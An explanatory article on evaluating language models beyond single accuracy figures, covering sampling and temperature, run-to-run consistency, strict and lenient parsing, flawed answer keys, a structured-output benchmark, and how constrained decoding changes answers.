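# Beyond accuracy in language model evaluation: correctness, run-to-run robustness and output-format compliance

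## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Evaluating a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, means testing it on questions or tasks whose results someone can check. The best-known result is the accuracy figure, the share of test questions the model answered correctly. Developers publish accuracy figures when they release a model, and companies that buy access to a model use these figures to choose a supplier and to judge whether an application is ready for customers.

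In many of these applications, other software acts on the model's answers without anyone reading each one, as when a model sorts insurance claims or fills in database records. High average accuracy is not enough in these cases, because the model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, or give the right answer in a form that the next program cannot read. Accuracy either counts these failures as ordinary wrong answers or misses them altogether, partly because of how a model produces text and partly because of how a test turns that text into a score.

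### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, describes generation as a loop. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit.

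A word sampled early in an answer influences every word after it. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of starting its answer with "Yes" and a 0.4 probability of starting with "No". Two people who send it the identical question will then get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and each answer may well come with a fluent justification.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. The model first gives each token a raw score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Raschka, a machine-learning author, gives the formula in an explainer on sampling, with T for the temperature:

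pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the strongest candidates and a higher one spreads it out, but neither changes the candidates' order. Raschka's example has five candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Setting T to 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one, which raises the leading token from 0.50 to 0.734 and cuts the last from 0.03 to 0.003. By the same arithmetic, a temperature of 2 would lower the leading token to about 0.35.

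The formula does not cover a temperature of zero, which would mean dividing by zero. By convention, many interfaces treat zero as an instruction to take the most likely token at every step, a method known as greedy decoding. Engineers often use this setting to get repeatable output, but it removes only the deliberate randomness. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how providers process requests in batches.

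Many newer models don't let users change the temperature. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it to zero where they could, but had to leave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, on the providers' defaults. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that a request with a temperature of 0.2 failed with an error message that the model supported only the default value of 1. Anyone who builds on such models has to accept some variation between runs and should know how much to expect.

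### What a test consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with rules for scoring them. An item is one question or task, with the means of grading its answer. A run is one complete attempt by the model at an item, with the prompt (the text the model receives) and the settings unchanged. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and a run a "trial". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also says "trial" but uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations, so it helps to check what "run" covers before comparing numbers from two documents.

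A grader, which turns a response into a score, may be a few lines of code that compare the response with a stored answer, a second language model working from a list of criteria, or a person. The software developer Willison wrote an evaluation tool, smevals, in which each grader is a sequence of checks. These can be as simple as looking for a particular string, which tests the response's content, or confirming that the output is valid XML, a data format, which tests its form. If a grader combines the results into a single pass or fail, a failure doesn't show whether the content, the form or both were wrong.

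Before code can grade a response, or act on it, a parser has to find the answer. A parser is a program that reads text according to fixed rules and passes on the values it finds. A lenient parser may search a whole paragraph for anything that resembles an answer; a strict one accepts only the exact form it expects. To make parsing easier, developers often ask the model to reply in JSON, a plain-text notation for data made up of named fields and their values. They may also supply a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that the output must have. For a model that handles refund requests, a schema and two replies might look like this:

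```
schema:     {"type": "object", "required": ["amount"], "properties": {"amount": {"type": "number"}}}
obeys it:   {"amount": 40}
breaks it:  {"amount": "forty dollars"}
```

Suppose a customer is owed a refund of 40 dollars, and the schema requires a field called "amount" that holds a number. The replies {"amount": 40} and {"amount": "forty dollars"} are both valid JSON, and a person would take them to mean the same thing, but a program that adds up refunds can't use the second. A chatty reply such as "Sure, the refund comes to 40 dollars" would fail even sooner, because it isn't JSON. The reply {"amount": 400} passes the schema check, which doesn't test whether the amount is right, but it would overpay the customer by 360 dollars.

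### Three questions in one number

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual metric, accuracy, as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. Each item scores 1 if the model's response passes and 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the average of these scores. The model usually gives one response per item. Rabanser and colleagues complain that benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, typically report a single accuracy number from a single run. They argue that readers cannot tell from this number whether the agent would succeed on the same task tomorrow.

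An item scores 1 only if, in a single run, the content was right and the parser could read it. The average therefore combines correctness, run-to-run robustness and output-format compliance in one figure.

In a piece on why open-ended output is hard to evaluate, Raschka describes a prompt that asks for a three-bullet summary of a technical report. One response covers every result but uses five bullets. Another is concise and well structured but misstates a number. A grader that requires both correct facts and the right format gives both responses zero, although a misstated number could mislead a reader and two extra bullets probably would not. Raschka prefers a separate score for each criterion, plus explicit checks for failures that should disqualify a response whatever its other merits.

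### Three models with the same score

Three hypothetical models each have an accuracy of 80% on the same 100 items. Model A gets the same 80 items right and the same 20 wrong on every run. Model B has a success probability p of 0.8 on every item, independently on each run. Model C always gets the content right, but on the same 20 items it always returns output that a strict parser cannot read.

One run per item cannot distinguish the two models. Model B's score would vary slightly between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points around 80, but a single run can't show that variation. If each model instead gets three runs on every item, and Model B's runs are independent, Model B has a 0.8³ = 0.512 chance of succeeding on all three runs of a given item and a 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 chance of succeeding on at least one. Researchers call these probabilities pass^3 and pass@3, respectively.

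| Model | Accuracy in one run | Success in all three runs | Success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% on average | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| C, strict parser | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C, text read by hand | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model A lacks some knowledge or skill, so asking it again wastes money. Its developers have to find out what the 20 failures have in common and then supply the missing information in the prompt, train the model further, or send such cases to another model or a person. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group as the work of Rabanser and colleagues, stresses that failures on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks permit targeted mitigation. Customers' requests will differ from the test items, so knowing the 20 failures helps only if they share some trait that software or staff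 can recognise in a new request, such as an amount in a foreign currency.

Model B can answer every item correctly, but not reliably. About 20 items fail in each pass through the test, but on average only 4 fail in both of two passes, so the failures in one pass are a poor guide to those in the next. The Princeton researchers' view that such a model cannot be deployed reliably seems too strong for an application that can run the model several times per request, because a vote among the runs will raise Model B's score, though not Model A's. Their view is about right if the application can run the model only once and each error does serious harm.

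Fixing Model C's errors does not require a better model. Clearer format instructions, a more tolerant parser or constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema, may recover the missing 20 points. But under a strict parser, Model C's row in the table is identical to Model A's, however many runs the tester adds, so a team that looks only at scores could pay for retraining when it needed only a few lines of code. To tell the two models apart, someone has to read the failed responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this for the same reason and gives formatting errors as one example of failures that aggregate scores may not show.

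Real models behave partly like Model A and partly like Model B, and the balance can change with the task. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Penguins in a Table consists of word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their performance varied more from question to question. They therefore behaved more like Model A on the penguin task and more like Model B on the logic task, a difference the average doesn't show.

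*CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark on matching different views of buildings, provides a cleaner case because the inputs were identical. Five models each answered the same 96 inputs twice. One of the models, Terra, got 46 right in each round, but 10 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, so it was right both times on only 36 inputs. A pure Model A would have had no changes, and a pure Model B, with p = 46/96 throughout, would have had about 24 in each direction. Terra is between the two, somewhat closer to A.

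*MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage applications, makes the bolder claim that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs, as in Model A, and few from chance. To support this, the researchers paired each question with two different sets of documents and calculated a risk ratio, which is a model's error rate on the second version when it had got the first wrong, divided by its error rate when it had got the first right. A ratio of 1 would mean that the errors were independent. The ratio was 10.7 for Gemini, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral.

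These ratios show that errors cluster on certain questions, but not that the model is always wrong on them. A model that had a 50% chance of being right on each run for one item in six, and answered all the others correctly, would have a ratio of 11 without being consistently wrong on any item. Distinguishing it from a model that is consistently wrong on some items requires running the same item repeatedly and measuring how often one wrong answer follows another.

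### Two words to watch

"Robustness" often refers to performance under changed conditions rather than across repeated runs. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, as quoted by Princeton University, defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions and "robustness" for changed conditions, such as a tool that stops responding or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) makes the same distinction, using "reproducibility" for the first and "robustness" for the second. Run-to-run robustness means only that an unchanged input keeps giving the same result, so a model can have a high degree of it and still fail when a question is reworded.

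"Compliance" is more confusing still, because a high figure can be good or bad. Rabanser and colleagues use it as a safety measure, the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of the limits set for it, such as a ban on exposing personal data. Safety researchers also speak of a model's compliance with harmful requests, where a high figure is bad. Format compliance means that the receiving software can read a response and that the response follows the required structure, whether or not its content is safe. A reply that leaks a customer's address can therefore be fully format-compliant.

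## Sorting responses into correct, wrong and unusable

A tester has to record what happened to every response, not just whether it passed, to distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one that has it but writes it in the wrong format. The record is of little use if the system changes during the test, so the tester first makes sure the system will stay the same.

### Fixing the system under test

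A test measures the model together with the provider or software that runs it, the prompt, the temperature, the output length limit and the parser. Testers should record all of these, along with the exact model version, and keep them fixed until the test is over. For *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) ran models on a desktop computer and also recorded the operating system, hardware type and quantisation, which is how coarsely the software rounds the model's internal numbers to save memory.

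The limit on output length can matter more than the choice of model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set. Verma kept the temperature at zero and varied only the maximum number of tokens per answer.

| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
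| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Someone who saw only the accuracy at 256 tokens would conclude that the model can solve half of these problems, when it can solve more than nine in ten. In a second series of tests, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens did not increase accuracy further, and the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. Reasoning models need a higher limit. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning, and its accuracy was 8.4%.

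Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no responses hit it, and reporting the share that do alongside every score. This is sound advice for measuring what a model can do. But if the application will have a tight limit, perhaps to save money, the test needs the same limit, because customers will get the cut-off answers too.

The software that runs the model can also change the result. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who ran one reasoning model on GSM8K with five such programs, using the same weights, prompts and hardware, and found a spread of 16.6 percentage points. A company that uses a model over the internet may not know which program the provider runs, but it can record the provider and the date.

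### Six classes of response

The tester works down the six classes in the table below and assigns each response to the first one that fits. The examples reuse the 40-dollar refund and its schema.

| Class | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or cut off | Nothing came back, or the output stopped before the answer was complete | `{"amou` |
| Refused | The model declined to answer | `I can't help with refund requests.` |
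| Unparseable | The model answered, but the parser can't read the answer | `Sure, the refund comes to 40 dollars` |
| Against the schema | The parser can read the answer, but it breaks the schema | `{"amount": "forty dollars"}` |
| Valid but wrong | The answer obeys the schema, but the content is wrong | `{"amount": 400}` |
| Valid and correct | The answer obeys the schema, and the content is right | `{"amount": 40}` |

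Responses in the first four classes are invalid because the receiving software can't extract the required answer from them. The invalid rate is their share of all responses.

Published tests usually have fewer classes. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, has four: correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures (the model wrote something, but the parser found no usable answer) and hard failures, such as a timeout or a crash. Under this scheme a refusal would count as an extraction failure. The finer division is useful because the remedies differ. A longer output limit helps with cut-off answers, and a better parser or clearer format instructions help with unparseable ones, but none of these helps with refusals.

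Evaluators need to decide how to score refusals before the test begins, because declining is sometimes the right answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as a grader with three labels, correct, incorrect and not attempted, and counted everything but "correct" as an error. That is reasonable if every question has an answer. In an application that answers from a company's documents, some questions won't have one, and Commey recommends counting both needless refusals and failures to refuse. The simplest way to do this is to include a value in the schema that means "the documents do not say". A justified refusal in that form is valid and correct, an unjustified one is valid but wrong, and the "refused" class contains only refusals that don't follow the format.

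Tests that contain only answerable items miss differences in how often models correctly decline to answer. Verma tested models on tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Llama-3.1-8B made the right call on 55.5% of the items that needed one, and Mistral-7B on 54.5%. When no available tool was suitable, Llama correctly made no call on 79.0% of items, and Mistral on only 46.0%.

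### Two success rates

The counts give two figures. Correctness among valid responses is the number of valid and correct responses divided by the number of valid ones. End-to-end success is the same number divided by all responses, including the missing ones. The invalid rate connects them:

end-to-end success = (1 − invalid rate) × correctness among valid responses

Here are 1,000 responses from each of two hypothetical models:

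| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or cut off | 10 | 5 |
| Refused | 10 | 5 |
| Unparseable | 120 | 5 |
| Against the schema | 60 | 5 |
| Valid but wrong | 80 | 180 |
| Valid and correct | 720 | 800 |
| **Invalid rate** | 20% | 2% |
| **Correctness among valid responses** | 720/800 = 90% | 800/980 = 81.6% |
| **End-to-end success** | 72% | 80% |

Model E is the better choice for immediate use. Model D could overtake it if someone fixes its output format, but the table doesn't show by how much. With perfect formatting, D would score between 72% and 92%, depending on how many of its 200 invalid responses contain a right answer. It would pass E's 80% if a repair recovered right answers from more than 80 of them. Reading a sample of the invalid responses would give an estimate of how many are recoverable.

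A model may lose the format mainly on long, complicated items, where its content is also more likely to be wrong. The invalid responses would then be right less often than the 90% measured among valid ones, and that figure would overstate the model's correctness because it excludes the hardest items. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives this as the reason for counting an unreadable answer as wrong and never dropping it. Correctness among valid responses is useful for diagnosis, but it should always appear with the invalid rate.

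### Strict and lenient parsing

Whether a response counts as valid depends on the parser. Commey's parser required the whole response to be JSON, so an introductory sentence or the markers around a block of code were enough to fail it. Llama 3 8B passed 0 of 30 items that asked it to extract data from text when given a minimal prompt, and 28 when the prompt spelled out the output requirements. The checks mostly tested form, so the score of 0 is almost no evidence of whether the model could find the right data.

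Much stronger models have the same trouble, and not only with JSON. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, the grader compares answers with the key by position, so a model that leaves out one line can lose the marks for every answer after it. The organisers also scored the outputs after a light clean-up, which removed item labels and unpacked answers that a model had put into one line of JSON. This raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The clean-up never lowered a score, though it made no difference where a model had left the answer empty.

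A lenient parser can also lower scores. Verma scored the same stored set of Qwen3-8B's answers to the GSM8K problems with three rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a "####" marker, a strict rule, gave 87.87%. A loose rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. This kind of mistake is worse than a failure to parse, because the response is counted as valid but wrong and the parser's error looks like the model's.

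A lenient parser can also give credit to responses that contain no answer. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, tried several extraction rules in turn and picked an option at random if the model had given no answer. The random picks made little difference, since the first rule found an answer in over 95% of outputs for most models. But if 20% of a model's responses to four-option questions were invalid, random picks would add about 5 percentage points to its accuracy.

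A test of end-to-end success should use the same parser as the application. If the application rejects a reply that starts with "Sure", the test should too. How strict the application's parser should be depends on how much harm a misreading would do. A lenient parser is fine for sorting film reviews. In a refund system, it might take the first number from "The customer asked for 400 dollars but is owed 40" and trigger a payment of 400 dollars, so it is safer to reject the reply and ask again.

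A lenient parser measures correctness better, provided that someone has checked its output by hand on a sample that includes awkward cases, such as responses with several numbers. The tester can store the raw responses and score them with both a lenient and a strict parser, without calling the model again. The difference between the two scores shows how much accuracy is lost to formatting errors.

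Scoring twice matters even more when comparing two models, because a strict parser can make a difference in answer format look like a difference in ability. Lyu studied models before and after training by reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics. Developers often report that such training also improves a model's results in other subjects. Many graders look for the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with a grader that read only the box, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with a grader that also accepted "The correct answer is B".

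The pattern held for four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points with the graders copied from public code and 4.0 with Lyu's grader. Across the pooled results, 82% of the gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. Lyu had written the fairer grader, which could have biased the result, but the share was 77% when language models independently read a sample of the responses. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from format, so the 82% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models.

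### When the grader is wrong

The grader may mark a right answer wrong even after the parser has found it. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, models lost marks for writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and for writing a range with a slightly longer dash than the key used. The researchers rewrote these items so that models chose from a list of options, then ran them again. Every model's score for answering without the policy text rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of the rise may be luck, since a model can guess from a list. The chance of a correct guess on the rewritten items went from zero to between 1.3% and 25%.

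A mismatch between parser and model can lower one score and inflate another. In Verma's tool-call test, one reasoning model wrote its calls in a notation that the standard parser couldn't read. The parser treated these calls as invalid, which cut the model's accuracy to 10.5%. It also counted them as decisions not to call a tool, so the model appeared to be correct on 97.5% of the items where no tool was suitable. Verma left the model out of the comparison.

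Some answer keys are wrong. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) gives an example from SciBench, a set of textbook problems. Event A has a probability of 0.8, event B has 0.5, and the probability that at least one of them happens is 0.9. The probability that both happen is therefore 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, but the key says 0.9, so a model that correctly answered 0.4 would be marked wrong every time.

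The rate of such errors varies widely between datasets. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which adapted English question sets for Korean speech tests, found errors in 5.1% of 4,308 answers. The rate was 13.4% in Web Questions, where many answers go out of date or have several acceptable forms, and 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems. The reviewers were language models, so these figures are less certain than a careful human count. For *SALUS* (2026), researchers checked by hand 200 tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers had left 47 of those 68 unchanged in their November 2025 update.

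The airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, were worse still. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 (*SABER*, 2025), according to Rabanser and colleagues. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned-up set, some answer keys contained wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous, or impossible because their dates had passed. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would score 52%.

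When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve, which is not very surprising, because an agent that fails a broken task five times out of five is perfectly consistent. The maintainers have since added corrected tasks to τ³-bench, a successor from March 2026, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ bench*. Reports of τ-bench scores should therefore state the version.

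Tasks that an agent can complete in several ways are especially hard to grade. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the checker had wrongly failed 5 of 23 such runs. On OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, the checkers missed valid alternative solutions in 14.0% of cases.

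Graders also pass work they should fail, and those errors are harder to notice because few people check work that passed. *Veritas* (2026) tested 133 altered versions of the reference solutions to Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Most of the 44 still met the requirements, but 10 did not. In the paper's setup, the original reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks.

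Given that last result, it makes sense to run the reference answer through the whole pipeline before testing any model, which takes little effort. If the reference answer fails, the key, the grader or the setup is at fault. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a success rate of 0% over many attempts is more likely to mean a broken task than an incapable model. After the first results come in, it helps to read the items that every model failed and a random sample of passes. Anyone who then corrects a key should rescore the stored responses of all models, not only the one whose failure revealed the error.

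### Checking structured output in order

For output with several fields, a single verdict of right or wrong hides too much. The following example is a shortened record from Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. The question is whether two film directors had the same nationality, and the right output contains five values:

```
{"directors": [{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
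               {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "Italian"}],
 "same_nationality": false}
```

The checks run from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. **Parse.** A standard JSON reader either accepts the text or doesn't. One missing bracket is enough to fail.
2. **Schema.** A validator confirms that the required fields are there and that each sits in the right place.
3. **Types.** The validator normally checks these too, but a separate count shows how many fields are affected. A model that puts `false` in quotation marks has written a piece of text, and some programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, which would reverse the answer.
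4. **Completeness.** A response that lists only Hal Ashby can obey the schema, because a list with one entry is still a list, but it contains only three of the five values.
5. **Exact values.** The grader compares each value with the key. "United States" in place of "American" leaves four of five right.

For a long time, most tests of structured output checked only whether the output obeyed a schema. The best known, *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), uses about 10,000 schemas from real software to compare six programs that apply constrained decoding. It tests constrained decoding more than the models themselves. A program's declared coverage is the share of schemas it accepts without an error, and its empirical coverage is the share for which the output obeyed the schema. Dividing empirical by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which shows how far a user can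 trust a program that has accepted a schema.

Suppose one program accepts 90 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 72, while another accepts 60 and produces valid output for 59. The first has higher coverage, but its compliance rate is 80%, against 98% for the second. Geng and colleagues found that, like the second program, the commercial services from OpenAI and Google supported relatively few schemas but rarely failed on those they accepted. The best of the six programs tested supported twice as many schemas as the worst. All six have changed since, so the ranking is out of date, but it is still useful to distinguish between accepting a schema and producing output that complies with it.

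Formats other than JSON have received less attention. Singh and colleagues mention StructEval, a 2025 test covering 18 formats, on which OpenAI's o1-mini averaged about 76 out of 100.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh and colleagues published their benchmark in April 2026 to measure whether the values in valid output are correct. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The benchmark had 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received transcripts of the scans and recordings, so the test doesn't measure how well they process images or audio.

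Seven metrics follow the order of the checks. The JSON pass rate is the share of responses that parse and fit the schema. Type safety is the share of values with the right type. Path recall is the share of expected fields that are present, and structure coverage also penalises extra fields. Value accuracy is the share of values that match the answer key exactly, while faithfulness gives partial credit for shared words. The last metric, perfect response, requires the whole response to match the answer key.

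If a response fails to parse or breaks the schema, its content scores are zero, even if most of the values are right. On the Wikipedia records, value accuracy also drops to zero when structure coverage is below 0.95. The response that listed only Hal Ashby has a structure coverage of 0.75, so its value accuracy would be zero despite its three correct values.

Value accuracy in this benchmark is therefore an end-to-end figure. Dividing it by the pass rate gives the value accuracy among valid responses, which the last column below adds to the published results:

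| Model | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Perfect responses | Value accuracy among valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% | 80.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.3% | 77.8% | 46.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 almost never broke the format, but about one value in five was wrong or missing, and fewer than half of its responses were entirely correct. A team that monitored only the format pass rate would have thought the system nearly flawless. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored 13.1 points below GPT-5.4 on value accuracy, but only 1.5 points below it among valid responses. Its main problem was the format, although its invalid responses may have been on harder records.

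The highest value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia texts (GLM-4.7), 67.2% on the transcripts of scanned documents (Gemma-4-31B) and 23.7% on the meeting transcripts (Gemini 2.5 Flash). No model led on more than one kind of source, and GPT-5.4 was third on Wikipedia texts but ninth on scans. The overall figures in the table don't show these differences, because the Wikipedia records account for about 93% of the weight. The results for scans are therefore more useful to someone who wants to process scanned invoices.

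Exact matching can mark correct answers wrong, so the best model's score of 23.7% doesn't mean it got three quarters of the facts wrong. Meeting transcripts are long, about 7,400 tokens on average, and many questions ask for things like decisions and action items, which people can word in many ways. Even "First of December" is marked wrong if the key has "December 1st". Exact matching also compares lists position by position, which makes sense for the lines of a receipt but not for a set of names. A response that named the two directors in the opposite order would have only one of its five values marked right.

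The partial-credit metric doesn't solve this problem. One model gave a product's target age group as "25 to 35" when the key had "15 to 35 years". The benchmark's formula gives this real error 0.57, because the two answers share "to" and "35", but gives the harmless "First of December" 0.40. A team that builds its own test can do better by comparing dates as dates, numbers as numbers and unordered lists as sets. Free text needs a grader that can judge meaning.

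The scores also call for caution because the researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall in the benchmark. They estimate that about 3% of the Wikipedia records still had errors after review, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models. They also ran every model at temperature zero with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the scores may not hold for applications that use other settings.

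## Enforcing an output format and its effect on correctness

When a model returns too many invalid responses, its developers can describe the format more clearly, train the model to follow it, or use software that blocks output outside the format. Each method can lower the invalid rate but can also change the content of the answers. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much a required format reduces accuracy, and why. Differences in schema length, token limits, and whether the model can reason before answering explain much of the disagreement.

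### Ways to get a required format

| Method | What the developer does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Describes the format in the prompt | Nothing |
| Examples | Puts correctly formatted answers in the prompt | Nothing |
| Training | Trains the model on formatted answers, or rewards it for producing them | Nothing |
| JSON mode | Switches on a setting that allows only valid JSON | The output parses, but may have the wrong fields |
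| Constrained decoding with a schema | Supplies a schema, and software blocks any token that would break it | The output obeys the schema, if the software supports the whole schema and the model finishes before the length limit |
| Forced function call | Makes the model reply by filling in the inputs of a function, a named operation in other software | The reply is a function call, though its inputs may still be invalid |

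Instructions and examples take little effort and can achieve a lot, as Llama 3 8B's improvement in Commey's test showed, while training takes more. In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn free-form manufacturing records into JSON. The reinforcement learning alone took about 20 hours on eight high-end processors. One of their rewards averaged the share of fields with the right value and a score for how close the output's length was to that of the correct answer. Valid JSON of the right length therefore gets half the maximum reward even if every value in it is wrong, so a team that trains for format should check the values separately.

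Developers often combine these methods, and constrained decoding also needs a format instruction in the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) excluded constrained decoding with prompts that didn't mention the format because it produced incoherent text.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds a filter to the loop in which a model generates text. Geng and colleagues set out the procedure, which runs once for every token:

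1. From the schema and the text so far, the software works out which tokens may come next.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. This step is called masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. It draws the next token from these and appends it to the text.

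If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and v(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is:

p′(t) = p(t) · v(t) / Σₛ p(s) · v(s)

The refund schema allows a digit after `{"amount": ` but not a quotation mark, so the model can't reply "forty dollars".

Suppose a developer asks a model which of two bids, A or B, meets the terms of a contract. Without a schema, the model would answer "neither" 60% of the time, A 25% and B 15%. The schema allows only A and B, so the mask removes "neither", and rescaling divides the other two probabilities by 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The model now answers A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%.

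The mask has cut the invalid rate from 60% to zero. If neither bid meets the terms, every response is now valid but wrong, and the program that receives it gets a verdict in place of the model's objection. If A is the right answer, the mask has raised the success rate from 25% to 62.5%. The compliance score is perfect in both cases, so it can't show whether the mask recovered right answers or only turned format failures into wrong answers. Adding "neither" to the permitted values solves the problem here. To find out whether a schema lacks such a value, a tester can run some items without the mask and read the invalid responses.

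### Why masking can change the preferred answer

Each answer in that example was a single token. When answers span several tokens, masking can also distort the choice among the permitted ones, because the software checks each token without accounting for how likely the model is to complete a valid answer from there.

Suppose a model that handles insurance claims is allowed to reply only "not covered" or "fully covered". Without this restriction, it would start with "not" 60% of the time, then continue with "enough information" in 90% of those cases and "covered" in 10%. It would start with "fully" the other 40% of the time, then continue with "covered" in 90% of those cases. The probability would therefore be 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "not covered" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "fully covered".

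One way to enforce the format is to sample from whole valid outputs, which preserves their relative probabilities. "Not covered" then has a probability of 0.06 / 0.42, or 14%, and "fully covered" has 86%. Masking gives a different result. The first mask changes nothing because "not" and "fully" are both permitted first words. After "not", the only permitted word is "covered", so its probability rises from 10% to 100%. The model therefore answers "not covered" 60% of the time, although "fully covered" was six times as likely before masking.

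For a complete output y, sampling among whole valid outputs means:

P(y) = p(y) · v(y) / Σ p(z) · v(z), summed over all complete outputs z

The simplest way to do this is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs until a valid one appears. That would take 2.4 attempts on average in the insurance example, but with a long schema the model might almost never produce a valid output. Lee and colleagues describe exact sampling as intractable and list several methods that approximate it. None of these methods lets the model answer "not enough information", because the schema still excludes that answer.

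Numbers can go wrong in the same way. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write 89,000 in a field that doesn't allow commas. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then write an extra zero, producing 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

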